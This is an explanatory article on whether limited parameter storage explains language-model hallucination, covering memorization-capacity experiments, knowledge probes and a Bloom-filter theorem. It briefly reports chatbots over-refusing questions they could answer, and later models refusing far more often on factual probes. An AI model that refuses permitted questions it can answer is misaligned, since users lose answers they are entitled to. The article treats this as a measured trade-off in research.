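# Limited storage as an explanation of hallucination in language models

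## What counts as a hallucination, and what is a stored fact?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as they state facts. Researchers call this hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

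This failure occurs in more than one model. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots replied "I don't know".

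One explanation for hallucination is that a model can't store every fact about the world, so it generates made-up answers about the facts it lacks. How much this explains depends on which errors count as hallucinations and on what it means for a model to store a fact.

### Errors about the world and errors about a text

The word "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output that reads well in the target language but no longer reflects the source sentence, according to Brunello's *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2026). Summarization researchers then applied it to any passage in a summary that the source document does not support, even if the passage is true, according to the history in Liu, Gangal and colleagues' *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025). By that standard, a true answer can be a hallucination. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025)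 gives the example of a prompt containing a text that dates Google's founding to 2001. A model that answers 1998 is right about Google but unfaithful to the text.

The meaning widened with general-purpose chatbots to include errors about the world. In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) sort hallucinations into conflicts with the user's input, conflicts with the model's own earlier output, and conflicts with established fact, and they observe that most recent research concerns the third kind. A wrong answer about Kalai's birthday is of this kind, as is every error that a shortage of storage could plausibly explain, because a model doesn't need to have stored information that it can read in the text in front of it.

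In the sense that matters for storage, a hallucination is a plausible false statement about the world that a model gives as fact. A wrong guess such as "I'm not sure, but perhaps 3 July" is a mistake but not a hallucination, because it warns the reader. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for this distinction in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, but only 35% of the 91 papers they audited defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should keep hallucination apart from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. Because definitions differ, hallucination rates from different tests are hard to compare. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that such comparisons are partly comparisons of definitions.

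"Confident" can also mean two things. Kim and colleagues call an answer confident if its wording expresses no doubt. Theorists usually mean the probability or score that a model attaches to a claim. An answer can be confident in one sense and not the other, and the birthday case may well be an example. DeepSeek-V3 stated each date without expressing doubt, but it gave three different dates in three tries, so it probably gave none of them a high probability.

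Researchers also disagree about the name. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) prefer "confabulation", the clinical word for filling gaps in memory with invented material, because a hallucination in psychiatry is a false perception and a language model doesn't perceive anything. Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term and reserve "confabulation" for answers that stay wrong however the question is worded.

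### How a model comes to give an answer

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has roughly 600 billion of them. Given some text, the function returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

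Developers set the parameters in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next word in a large body of text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the word that came next. The log loss, also called cross-entropy, measures how well the model predicts. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word, averaged over the text. A word given a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the amount added grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. In post-training, developers train the model to follow instructions and answer questions, often with the help of human ratings.

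Neither stage gives the model a database of facts to consult. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains to life scientists that a model predicts plausible continuations and does not look up verified facts. Unless a search tool or the prompt supplies the information, anything the model outputs about Adam Kalai must come from its parameters.

Pretraining tends to produce calibration, which means that a model's probabilities match how often it is right. For example, if a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Kalai and colleagues explain why pretrained models come close to this, at least in a weak sense. If scaling up the probabilities of all the statements the model rates as likely, and adjusting the others to match, would lower the log loss, training will generally make that easy improvement. OpenAI's 2023 measurements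 of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this explanation. The model was well calibrated after pretraining, and reinforcement learning, a post-training method, made it less so.

Good calibration does not prevent false answers. A model with no information about someone's birthday could give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but if the model had to name a date, it would be wrong 364 times in 365.

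A model that lacks a fact can still abstain, which means declining to answer, for instance with "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it uses a table of questions and answers plus a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concludes that hallucinations are avoidable in principle because models can abstain. This is a problem for any explanation based on storage, because limited storage can explain why a model lacks a fact but not why it makes one up.

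### Random facts, rules and bits

A model doesn't need to store every true statement separately, because it can infer some from others. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, illustrate this with family relations. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a model that stores these two facts and the rule for grandmothers can infer that Carol is Alice's grandmother. A random fact is one that a model must store because it can't be inferred from other facts, such as Bob's birthday. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, give phone numbers and biographical details as examples.

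Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". Over ten trials it answered two or three, but the right answer is one. Counting letters follows a rule, so a lack of room for facts is a poor explanation of this error. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly, but no model could work out the birthday this way.

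However, rules and random facts share the same storage. Xu and colleagues divide the information that a model keeps about its training data into the rules, the facts that the rules don't determine, and a residue that records only which examples happened to appear in training. These parts add up to the total, so if the total is fixed, storing more rules or residue leaves less room for random facts such as birthdays.

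The unit for all this is the bit, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Eight such questions can tell 256 possibilities apart and nine can tell 512 apart, so a date among 365 equally likely ones needs something in between:

log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits.

A random fact with K equally likely answers takes log₂ K bits to store. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, work through a case with ten possible answers, where each fact takes about 3.32 bits and a memory of 160 bits holds about 48 facts. This count covers only the answers, so the same memory would hold fewer facts if the model also had to store which questions it has answers to.

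Log loss, calculated with base-2 logarithms, is also measured in bits. If a model guesses a birthday blindly, giving the correct date a probability of 1/365, its loss on that date is 8.5 bits; if it has stored the date and gives it probability 1, the loss is zero. Storing a fact therefore reduces the loss, each time the fact comes up, by the number of bits the fact takes up in memory.

A fact can also be partly stored. Five bits about a birthday would narrow 365 dates down to about 11, and a model that picked one of the 11 at random would be wrong ten times in eleven. It would do much better by using the same storage to keep some birthdays in full. At an average of five bits per person, it could store nearly 59 in every hundred birthdays and guess the others. The effect of limited storage on a model's answers therefore depends on how training allocates the bits as well as on how many there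 are.

Guo and Li define a model's memory budget for a set of facts as the number of bits about those facts that its trained parameters contain in practice. They argue that this budget can be far smaller than the parameters would allow, because training methods tend to discourage pure memorization and because knowledge of language and reasoning takes precedence over random facts, since it lowers the loss on far more text. A model may therefore lack the budget for a million birthdays, even though these come to only 8.5 million bits, about one megabyte, and hundreds of billions of parameters would seem to have room for them many times over, whatever the exact number of bits a parameter can hold. The capacity argument requires only that the budget for some family of facts be smaller than the number of bits needed to store them all, even if the model is not physically full.

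### The capacity argument and its rivals

In plain steps the argument runs as follows.

1. The random facts that people might ask about take more bits than the model's memory budget for them provides.
2. Training must therefore compress them, and compression at this rate loses detail, so the parameters no longer separate every true statement from every false one.
3. The lost detail appears as false claims: some false statements end up with the same high confidence as the facts.

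Wang and colleagues compare a language model to a compressed database. If a record is missing, the system has to guess. If the record is there but compression has removed some of its detail, the system may return the wrong value even though the fact was in the data.

The third step needs the most support. Compression would also cause errors in a model that lost half the birthdays and answered "I don't know" when asked for them, and Guo and Li criticize earlier versions of the argument for leaving this gap. They address it with a theorem about an idealized model trained on every fact, in clean data, to judge whether statements are true. When memory is limited and facts are rare among plausible statements, as one true birthday is among 364 false ones, the model with the lowest log loss gives the same high confidence to all the facts and to a fraction of the falsehoods.

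According to the capacity account, models hallucinate because they have too little storage for the facts, and treating some falsehoods as facts is the best use of the storage they have. Four rival accounts propose other causes. On the coverage account, which Kalai and colleagues defend for pretrained models, hallucinations concern facts that appeared too rarely in the training text, or never. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, favour the access account, according to which the parameters hold the fact but the question fails to bring it out. On the representation account, the problem is in the network's internal codes, either because the codes for different facts interfere with one another or because an internal signal of knowing switches on when the relevant facts are missing. On the training account, post-training and grading train models to answer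 when they do not know, since a guess may earn a point and "I don't know" usually earns none.

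## How many facts can a language model store?

The capacity argument assumes that the facts people might ask about take more bits than a model can store. Testing this requires knowing how much a model of a given size can hold at best, and how much of that capacity ordinary training leaves for rare facts. Researchers have measured the maximum fairly well, though mostly in small models. They know much less about the share left for rare facts.

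### Counting the bits in a trained model

Researchers infer what a model has stored from its predictions, because they can't read a list of facts off its parameters. They train the model on random data of known size and compare its log loss with that of blind guessing. Because the data are random, each bit of improvement over blind guessing is a bit stored in the model's parameters.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, did this with invented people. A program gave each person a gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, and wrote them up as short biographies. With 2 genders, 67,200 dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers to choose from, one person's details come to

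log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits.

Each biography also gave the city where the person worked, but this followed from the employer and so added no bits. If a model with P parameters trains on N people, its storage in bits per parameter is

R = N × (47.6 − L + B) / P,

where L is the model's remaining loss on a person's details, in bits, and B is the smaller number of bits it has learned about which names occur. A model that knows every detail has L = 0 and gets full credit. A model that guesses blindly has L = 47.6 and gets credit only for names.

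The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth, width and the choice among common designs made little difference. To check that the models could use what they had stored, Allen-Zhu and Li trained each one to answer questions about half of the people, then asked it about the other half. Each model could answer questions about most of the facts it had memorized.

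A model's parameters take up more space than the knowledge they store. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 16-bit parameters, then rounded them to 8 bits (quantization) with almost no loss of knowledge. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the knowledge stored to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure with meaningless data. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a set of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704. As they added strings, the total that a model memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit parameters instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. The levelling off matters more to the capacity account than the exact figure, because it shows that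 a model can store only a limited amount.

Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter probably comes from what the two teams counted. In a random string, every token is something to memorize. A biography also contains English sentences, which take up parameters but aren't counted in the formula above. Consistent with this, storage fell slightly when Allen-Zhu and Li had another language model rewrite the biographies, which added irrelevant details. The amount of training also matters, since their figure halved to about 1 bit per parameter with 100 exposures instead of 1,000. Neither paper has an experiment that separates these causes.

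Both figures could also be too low, because they measure how much the models learned, which may be less than their parameters could hold under perfect training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which repeats the random-data test on very small models, gives the same warning about its own results. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to the limit by tuning the training settings much more thoroughly and allowing up to 40,000 exposures. They used random facts made of a subject, a relation and an object, and looked for the smallest model that could learn all of them. The network needed to be only modestly wider to learn 49,920 facts than to learn 45. They conclude that language models may hold substantially more than earlier estimates suggest.

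That conclusion depends on which parameters one counts. Each subject and object in these experiments had its own token, and a model's embedding table has a row of parameters for every token. For the largest set, the network's layers had only 4,617 parameters, but the table had more than 300,000. When Basareh and colleagues counted all the parameters, they measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the larger sets, with signs of levelling off. This agrees closely with the biography result. A commercial model has a fixed vocabulary and can't add a row for every new person, and Basareh and colleagues did not test whether their favourable growth rate would hold under that restriction.

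### What a trillion parameters could hold

A trillion parameters at 2 bits each hold 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes. The total would be 450 gigabytes at 3.6 bits per parameter and 125 gigabytes at 1 bit per parameter, the figure for 100 exposures.

A model could store the details of about 42 billion of the invented people in 250 gigabytes, roughly five times the number of people alive, if it did not also have to learn their names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. This estimate is loose, because it assumes that the two sources, which they put at about 20 billion words, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than one bit per word.

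Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, gave a much more pessimistic estimate for Wikidata, the open database of facts that supports Wikipedia. They trained models of up to half a billion parameters on real facts, such as a company's founding date, and defined capacity as the largest number of facts a model could be trained on and still reproduce at least 95% of them exactly. Capacity grew linearly with the number of parameters. From this trend, they estimated that memorizing Wikidata's 15 billion facts would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data, which they judged almost implausible in ordinary pretraining.

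The size now looks plausible, since by 2026 the open models Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had about 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion parameters. The 100 passes are the harder condition to meet, because pretraining usually makes about one. Lu and colleagues' models could reproduce almost no facts accurately with fewer than roughly 35 passes, and their capacity kept rising until about 1,000.

Their estimate also implies that each fact takes a lot of storage. A trillion parameters for 15 billion facts is 67 parameters per fact, enough to store 133 bits at 2 bits per parameter. Picking one value out of a million takes only 20 bits. If the typical Wikidata fact took 20 bits, the whole database would fit in 150 billion parameters.

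Imperfect training may explain much of the difference. Basareh and colleagues point out that Lu and colleagues measured how capacity grows with model size after only 50 to 200 passes, far fewer than it takes for capacity to stop rising, and tuned only some of the settings. Tuning affects whether a model saves space on facts that follow from other facts. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the longitudes of two companies and the gap between them took as much room as unrelated facts. Basareh and colleagues found the same when they tuned only two settings, but their fully tuned models needed less room when some facts followed from others.

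### Why the budget for rare facts is smaller

These totals assume that a model sees every fact hundreds of times and has little else to learn. But in a single pass over web text during pretraining, a model may see the capital of the United States a million times, as Allen-Zhu and Li note, and an obscure person's birthday once.

They also tested the effect of mixing useful facts with irrelevant ones. One eighth of the training text was about the people of interest, each with 100 exposures, and the rest came from biographies of 100 million other people. The models stored only about one twentieth as much of the useful information as they did with the same 100 exposures and no irrelevant text. If a trillion-parameter model had the same proportional loss, its storage would shrink from 125 gigabytes to about 6, though that is a long extrapolation from small models.

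The clutter caused this loss by slowing the learning of the useful facts, not by filling the model. The 100 million people in the clutter appeared 0.2 times or fewer on average, so most never appeared, and the models learned almost nothing about them. With 1,000 exposures, the models recovered most of the loss. Clutter that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm. Placing a special marker before the useful biographies, as a web address might mark a reliable site, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

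This result makes it harder to decide between the capacity and coverage accounts. A model may have a small memory budget because it has too few parameters, or because the facts appeared too few times in its training, which is the coverage account's explanation. Two models with the same number of parameters can have very different memory budgets for the same facts.

Competition for storage from the rest of the training text fits the capacity account better. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 of the text's size on disk. Most of the text is predictable and would compress well, but not by a factor of 2,000. When Morris and colleagues trained small models on growing amounts of real text, the models memorized particular passages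 until they reached capacity. Beyond that point, they memorized less and began to predict unseen text better. One explanation the paper offers is that a model that can't store every passage has to store what passages have in common. A random fact has nothing in common with other facts, so it should be among the things the model doesn't store.

Guo and Li also point to this competition, and they put the budget for random facts orders of magnitude below the number of parameters. However, they give a theoretical argument for a modelling assumption and did not measure the budget of a real model.

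### Testing models of known size

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked existing models obscure questions and compared their scores with their sizes. The test has 1,400 questions, with 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask for the founding year of an institution such as a museum or university. Others ask for a computer scientist's subfield and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author. Li left out questions that a model could answer by calculating or applying a rule.

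Six "landmark" models of increasing capability, from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, define seven tiers of questions. A question belongs to the third tier, for instance, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the next smaller one does not. The seventh tier contains the questions that none of the six answered correctly. A model's score is its average accuracy over the tiers, with no penalty for wrong answers.

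Li fitted a line to 93 open models whose sizes are public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters) + a constant.

Every tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 16 percentage points. The fit has an R² of 0.910, so size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores among these models.

Some of this close fit comes from the way Li chose the questions. Li dropped about 15% of candidates because a smaller landmark got them right and a larger one got them wrong, which favors questions on which size helps. Size also explained 90% of the variation on SimpleQA, a separate test of short factual questions, although only ten of the models had published scores.

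Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which divide their parameters into groups and use only some groups for each token. Among 41 such models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better (R² of 0.67) than the number active for each token (0.41), as one would expect if facts are spread over all the groups. Similarly, in the biography experiments, a model with 32 experts per layer stored only 1.3 times less than an ordinary model of the same total size while using 8.8% of its parameters at a time. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, caution that the R² values exaggerate the difference because most of the models have similar numbers of active parameters. In the first version of the study, estimates of a model's size from its score were typically off by a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones.

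The result that most favours the capacity account comes from Li, who found no detectable gain over time in factual accuracy at a fixed size among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. The estimated gain was 0.13 percentage points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). On the same kind of comparison, scores rose by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and by 0.8 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Developers evidently learned to get much more reasoning, but not many more obscure facts, out of a given number of parameters.

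Sturb and LawrenceC reanalysed the data from the first version in several ways, such as comparing models only within the same family, and the trend stayed flat each time. This does not prove that no progress occurred. The top of Li's interval is about 4 points a year, as much as a model would gain from being 1.8 times larger. The analysis also did not control for the models' training text. If developers of newer models chose text that was better for reasoning but no richer in obscure facts, the trend would also be flat.

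### Refusals and wide margins

Li designed the test partly to estimate the sizes of closed models, which their developers keep secret, but the method is weak for this purpose. The 90% prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to three times it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Only a few of the open models used to fit the line have a trillion parameters or more, so the fit is based on little data for models that large.

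The choice of scoring rule can change an estimate even more. The first version of the study put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to a statement in the paper, and that more than 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism and, in the revised version, removed the penalty for wrong answers and 89 faulty questions.

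Refusals cause a different problem, because under the revised scoring "I don't know" earns the same zero as a false answer, so a cautious model looks smaller than it is. With thinking turned off, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered 73.5% correctly, Opus 4.7 answered 67.6% and Opus 4.8 answered 61.9%. Taken literally, these scores would mean that the model shrank from 1.3 trillion parameters to 236 billion over two releases. Li attributes the decline to the later models' much higher rate of refusal. Among earlier models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of fifth-tier questions and its successor, Sonnet 4, refused 85%. Sonnet 4 may well have known many of the same facts, but its refusals don't show whether it did.

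The probes therefore give at most an upper limit on the share of these facts that a model lacks. They do not measure its hallucination rate, because an answer of "I don't know" gets the same score as an invented founding year.

### Does a link with size mean that models are full?

Full models could produce the straight line, though the line may not mean that models have run out of room. Suppose that each model stores facts until it has no space left, starting with those that appear most often in the training text, and that ten times the parameters hold ten times the facts. If the questions are spread evenly from common to obscure on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in size lets the model answer another equally large group of questions and adds the same number of points to its score. Li gives a similar explanation, in which the frequency cut-off moves to rarer facts as models grow.

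However, models with plenty of spare capacity could produce the same line. Larger models also memorize faster, according to earlier work that Basareh and colleagues cite. If a large model needs 10 exposures to learn a fact and a small one needs 100, the large one will store more rare facts even if both are far below their limits. The cut-off would then mark the number of exposures needed to learn a fact, and more exposures would help without adding parameters.

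Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured how often models reproduced passages from their training data verbatim. The rate rose log-linearly with the size of the model, the number of copies of a passage in the data, and the length of the prompt. A longer prompt doesn't change what the parameters store, so the models must have stored some of the text they failed to produce from a short prompt. A low score on factual questions might likewise reflect poor access to stored facts as well as missing facts.

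A model's size limits how much it can store, and the line is good evidence that larger models know more rare facts. To show that a model has reached its limit, researchers would have to train it on more facts and find that the total it knows stops rising. They would need to give it ample exposures to the new facts and keep the old ones in training. Morris and colleagues saw the total stop rising with random strings. Lu and colleagues came close to such a test when they gave a model 10% more company facts than its estimated maximum, and it failed to learn them all even after 3,000 passes. The models in these tests had at most half a billion parameters, and the researchers trained them on little except the facts they were counting.

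## Why would limited storage produce confident errors instead of silence?

Too little storage explains why a model fails to store some birthdays, but the model could still answer "I don't know" when asked for one of them. Explaining hallucination by limited storage also requires a reason why the model would accept false birthdays as facts.

Looser versions of the argument don't explain why a model short on storage would make confident errors instead of saying it doesn't know. In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that has used nearly all its capacity, then add one question whose answer is a long random string. The model has no room for the string, so it gives the right answer a probability close to zero. They count this as a severe hallucination because their measure depends only on how little probability the right answer gets. But a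 model that replied "I don't know" would also give the string a probability close to zero and get the same bad score.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, use a counting argument. Programs of at most c bits can describe only about 2^c different models. There are far more ways to pair questions with answers, so for most of these pairings no such model gets every answer right. They count any output that differs from the truth as a hallucination, including an admission of ignorance, so their argument shows that compression causes errors but not that the errors are confident falsehoods.

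Guo and Li explain the confident errors by comparing a language model to a Bloom filter, a data structure that accepts every item it has stored but sometimes also accepts one it never stored.

### How a Bloom filter works

Burton Bloom proposed the filter in 1970 and gave the example of a program that hyphenates words. Of 500,000 words, 90% follow simple rules, and the other 50,000 need a slow lookup on disk. If the program keeps a compact record of the exceptions in fast memory, it can skip the lookup for most other words.

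The record starts as a row of bits, all set to 0. To add a word, the program applies several hash functions, which are fixed formulas that each turn a word into an apparently random position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a word, it computes the word's positions and reads the bits there. If any bit is 0, the word can't be in the set. If all are 1, the program accepts the word. The program therefore accepts every word it added, but it can also accept a word it never added if other words happened to set the same bits.

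A false positive in this program causes one unnecessary disk lookup, a minor drawback given the memory saved. The record is small because it doesn't contain the words. In the best designs, each extra bit per word halves the false-positive rate, however long the words are.

The filter's errors resemble hallucinations because it treats some items outside the set exactly like items in the set. Nobody chooses this behaviour for a language model, as a programmer does for the filter, but Guo and Li show that log loss favours it.

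### The least memory per fact

Guo and Li idealize a language model as a membership tester for a list of u plausible statements, such as "Adam Kalai's birthday is 3 July". Of these statements, n are facts, picked at random, and n is a tiny fraction of u. Training on the facts leaves the tester in some memory state, which for a language model is its parameters. Given any statement from the list, the tester returns a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the statement is a fact.

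Their main theorem relates memory to how differently the tester scores facts and falsehoods. Let P be the distribution of scores that facts receive and Q the distribution that falsehoods receive. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far P differs from Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible scores x. It is the average evidence, in bits, that a fact's score gives for its being a fact. The divergence is zero if facts and falsehoods get the same scores, and infinite if some facts get a score that no falsehood ever gets. Guo and Li prove that, as facts become sparser, the least memory per fact that achieves a given level of error approaches the smallest KL divergence compatible with that level of error.

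For a tester that simply accepts or rejects statements, a counting argument shows where the bits go. Suppose that the tester accepts all n facts and a share q of the falsehoods. If facts are sparse enough, it accepts about qu statements in total. A single memory state works for any set of n facts that all lie among those qu statements. A random statement lies among them with probability q, so n random statements all do with probability of about qⁿ. Each memory state therefore works for only a share qⁿ of the possible sets of facts, and the tester needs at least 1/qⁿ states to cover them all. Telling that many states apart takes

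log₂(1/qⁿ) = n log₂(1/q) bits,

or log₂(1/q) bits per fact. Computer scientists have known this bound for filters since 1978, and Guo and Li's theorem includes it as a special case.

For example, suppose the list pairs every plausible name with every date, and most of the names belong to nobody in the training data. With 8 bits per fact, q is 1/256. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so on average the tester accepts about 1.4 wrong birthdays per person along with the right one. With 12 bits per fact, q is 1/4,096, and the average falls to about 0.09, or one wrong birthday for every 11 people.

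### Why log loss favours false positives

The counting argument covers a tester that accepts every fact. A tester could instead save memory by giving some facts low scores, or by giving middling scores to statements it can't identify as true or false. Guo and Li prove that, under log loss, both options use memory less effectively than accepting every fact.

The log loss on a fact with score x is −ln x, and on a falsehood it is −ln(1 − x). For a given amount of memory, a single arrangement is best:

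- every fact gets the same score s;
- a share q of the falsehoods also gets the score s;
- all other falsehoods get the score 0.

Guo and Li first fix Q, the distribution of scores on falsehoods, and find the best distribution of scores on facts. It is Q reweighted by a power of the score, which makes high scores more common and removes the score 0. They then look for the best Q. Each possible score has a net penalty, which combines the loss it causes on falsehoods with the memory it saves, and the best Q uses only the scores with the lowest net penalty. The penalty is lowest at exactly two scores, 0 and some higher score s, so falsehoods can score only 0 or s. Since the reweighting removes 0, all facts score s.

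In this arrangement, facts score s with probability 1 and falsehoods score s with probability q, so the KL divergence is log₂(1/q), the same number of bits per fact as in the counting argument.

Log loss gives some intuition for the result. The loss is infinite if a fact gets a score of 0, so a tester that had forgotten some facts would have to give a positive score to every statement that might be one of them. It couldn't tell forgotten facts from falsehoods, so nearly all the falsehoods would get this score too, and each would add to the loss. If the tester instead mistook a share q of the falsehoods for facts, only those would add to the loss.

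No procedure that uses only the score can separate the facts from the false positives, because they all have the same score, s. If a developer accepts only statements that score above some threshold, the filter will accept all of them when the threshold is below s and reject all of them when it is above s.

### How confident are the errors?

The amount of memory determines q, but s also depends on how heavily training weighs facts against falsehoods. If the average losses on facts and on falsehoods count equally, the best value of s is 1/(1 + q). At 8 bits per fact this is 0.996, so the model is very confident in its false positives.

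The result is different if training gives equal weight to each of a person's 365 possible birthdays. At 8 bits per fact, the tester accepts the right date and, on average, about 1.4 wrong ones. The best score it can give each accepted date is the share that are right, about 41%. A system that reported this score would warn the reader that the date is uncertain. At 12 bits per fact, the score rises to 92%, but the tester then rarely accepts a wrong date.

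Xu and colleagues prove a related result about calibration. If a tester's scores are calibrated, at least 90% of the statements that it scores at 90% or more are true. Confident errors can therefore outnumber confident truths only if the scores are miscalibrated for the statements that people ask about. This could happen if a model learns from text in which most statements are true and then judges many false ones. Such a mismatch is plausible because web pages do not usually list the 364 wrong birthdays for each person, but neither team measured it in a language model.

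### The trade-off with over-refusal

Developers can also aim for something other than low log loss. For a tester that only accepts or rejects, forgetting is an option, and Guo and Li's theorem gives the exact exchange rate between the two kinds of error. Xu and colleagues express it as a limit on the false-positive rate. In bits, their formula is

q ≥ 2^(−(b + h(a)) / a),

where b is the number of bits per fact, a is the acceptance of true facts, and h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a), which is never more than 1. When the tester accepts every fact, the limit is 2^(−b), as before. At 8 bits per fact it works out as follows.

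| True facts accepted | Lowest possible false-positive rate | Wrong birthdays accepted per person |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 256 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 1 in 680 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 1 in 3,400 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 1 in 262,000 | 0.001 |

The rate falls quickly because a tester that gives up half the facts can use 16 bits for each of the others. It needs no memory to track which half it gave up, since it can, for example, reject every statement about people whose names fall in the second half of the alphabet.

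Guo and Li emphasize that the rate of accepted falsehoods never reaches zero. A tester that accepts any share of the facts and no falsehoods needs memory per fact that grows without limit as the list of plausible statements does. Limited memory therefore rules out a "reverse Bloom filter" that misses some facts but never accepts a falsehood. They see the same trade-off in over-refusal, where a chatbot that has learned to decline questions it can't answer also declines some that it can.

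Still, the table weakens the claim that limited storage forces models to hallucinate often. A tester with 8 bits per fact could avoid nearly all false positives about birthdays by giving up a quarter to a half of the facts. Limited storage makes some errors unavoidable, and log loss turns them into false positives.

A developer can't get these gains by adding refusals to a tester that already minimizes log loss. The tester gives facts and false positives the same score, so any refusals would have to be random. Refusing half of the accepted statements would lose half the facts and lower the false-positive rate from 1 in 256 to 1 in 512. To reach 1 in 262,000, the developer would have to train the tester for a different goal from the start.

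### Experiments with random strings and book numbers

The theorem describes the best possible tester, but ordinary training might produce something different. Guo and Li checked this by training small transformers, the type of network that most language models use, on random strings of 15 letters. They picked 15,145 of the 26¹⁵ possible strings as facts. Each training step used all the facts and an equal number of new random strings labelled as false. The networks had two layers and 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters. Storing the list of facts exactly would take about 58 bits per string, and the middle network had only one parameter per string.

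The networks gave high scores to the facts and to a visible share of the false strings. The scores spread out around the predicted value, especially when training put little weight on facts. Guo and Li estimated the KL divergence from histograms of the scores and found that it was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the losses the networks reached. The networks stored close to 2 bits per parameter, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments.

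Putting more weight on facts raised their scores, but it also raised the scores of more false strings and reduced the information stored per fact. Guo and Li therefore suggest that training should emphasize rejecting falsehoods.

They also tested whether facts need to be extremely sparse. When facts made up 0.3% or 3% of the possible strings, the divergence was 12% to 20% above the minimum. At 30%, it was 40% to 45% above, but the pattern of scores looked the same.

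A second set of experiments used Qwen3.5-2B, an open language model with 2 billion parameters. Guo and Li froze the model's original parameters and trained a small number of added ones, a common method called LoRA. The model had to learn 10,000 facts, either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had realistic prefixes and valid check digits, so the model couldn't reject them based on their format.

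Across twelve training runs, the divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum. Random numbers and ISBNs gave similar results, so whatever the model had learned about ISBNs in pretraining didn't improve the final trade-off, although pretraining did make learning faster.

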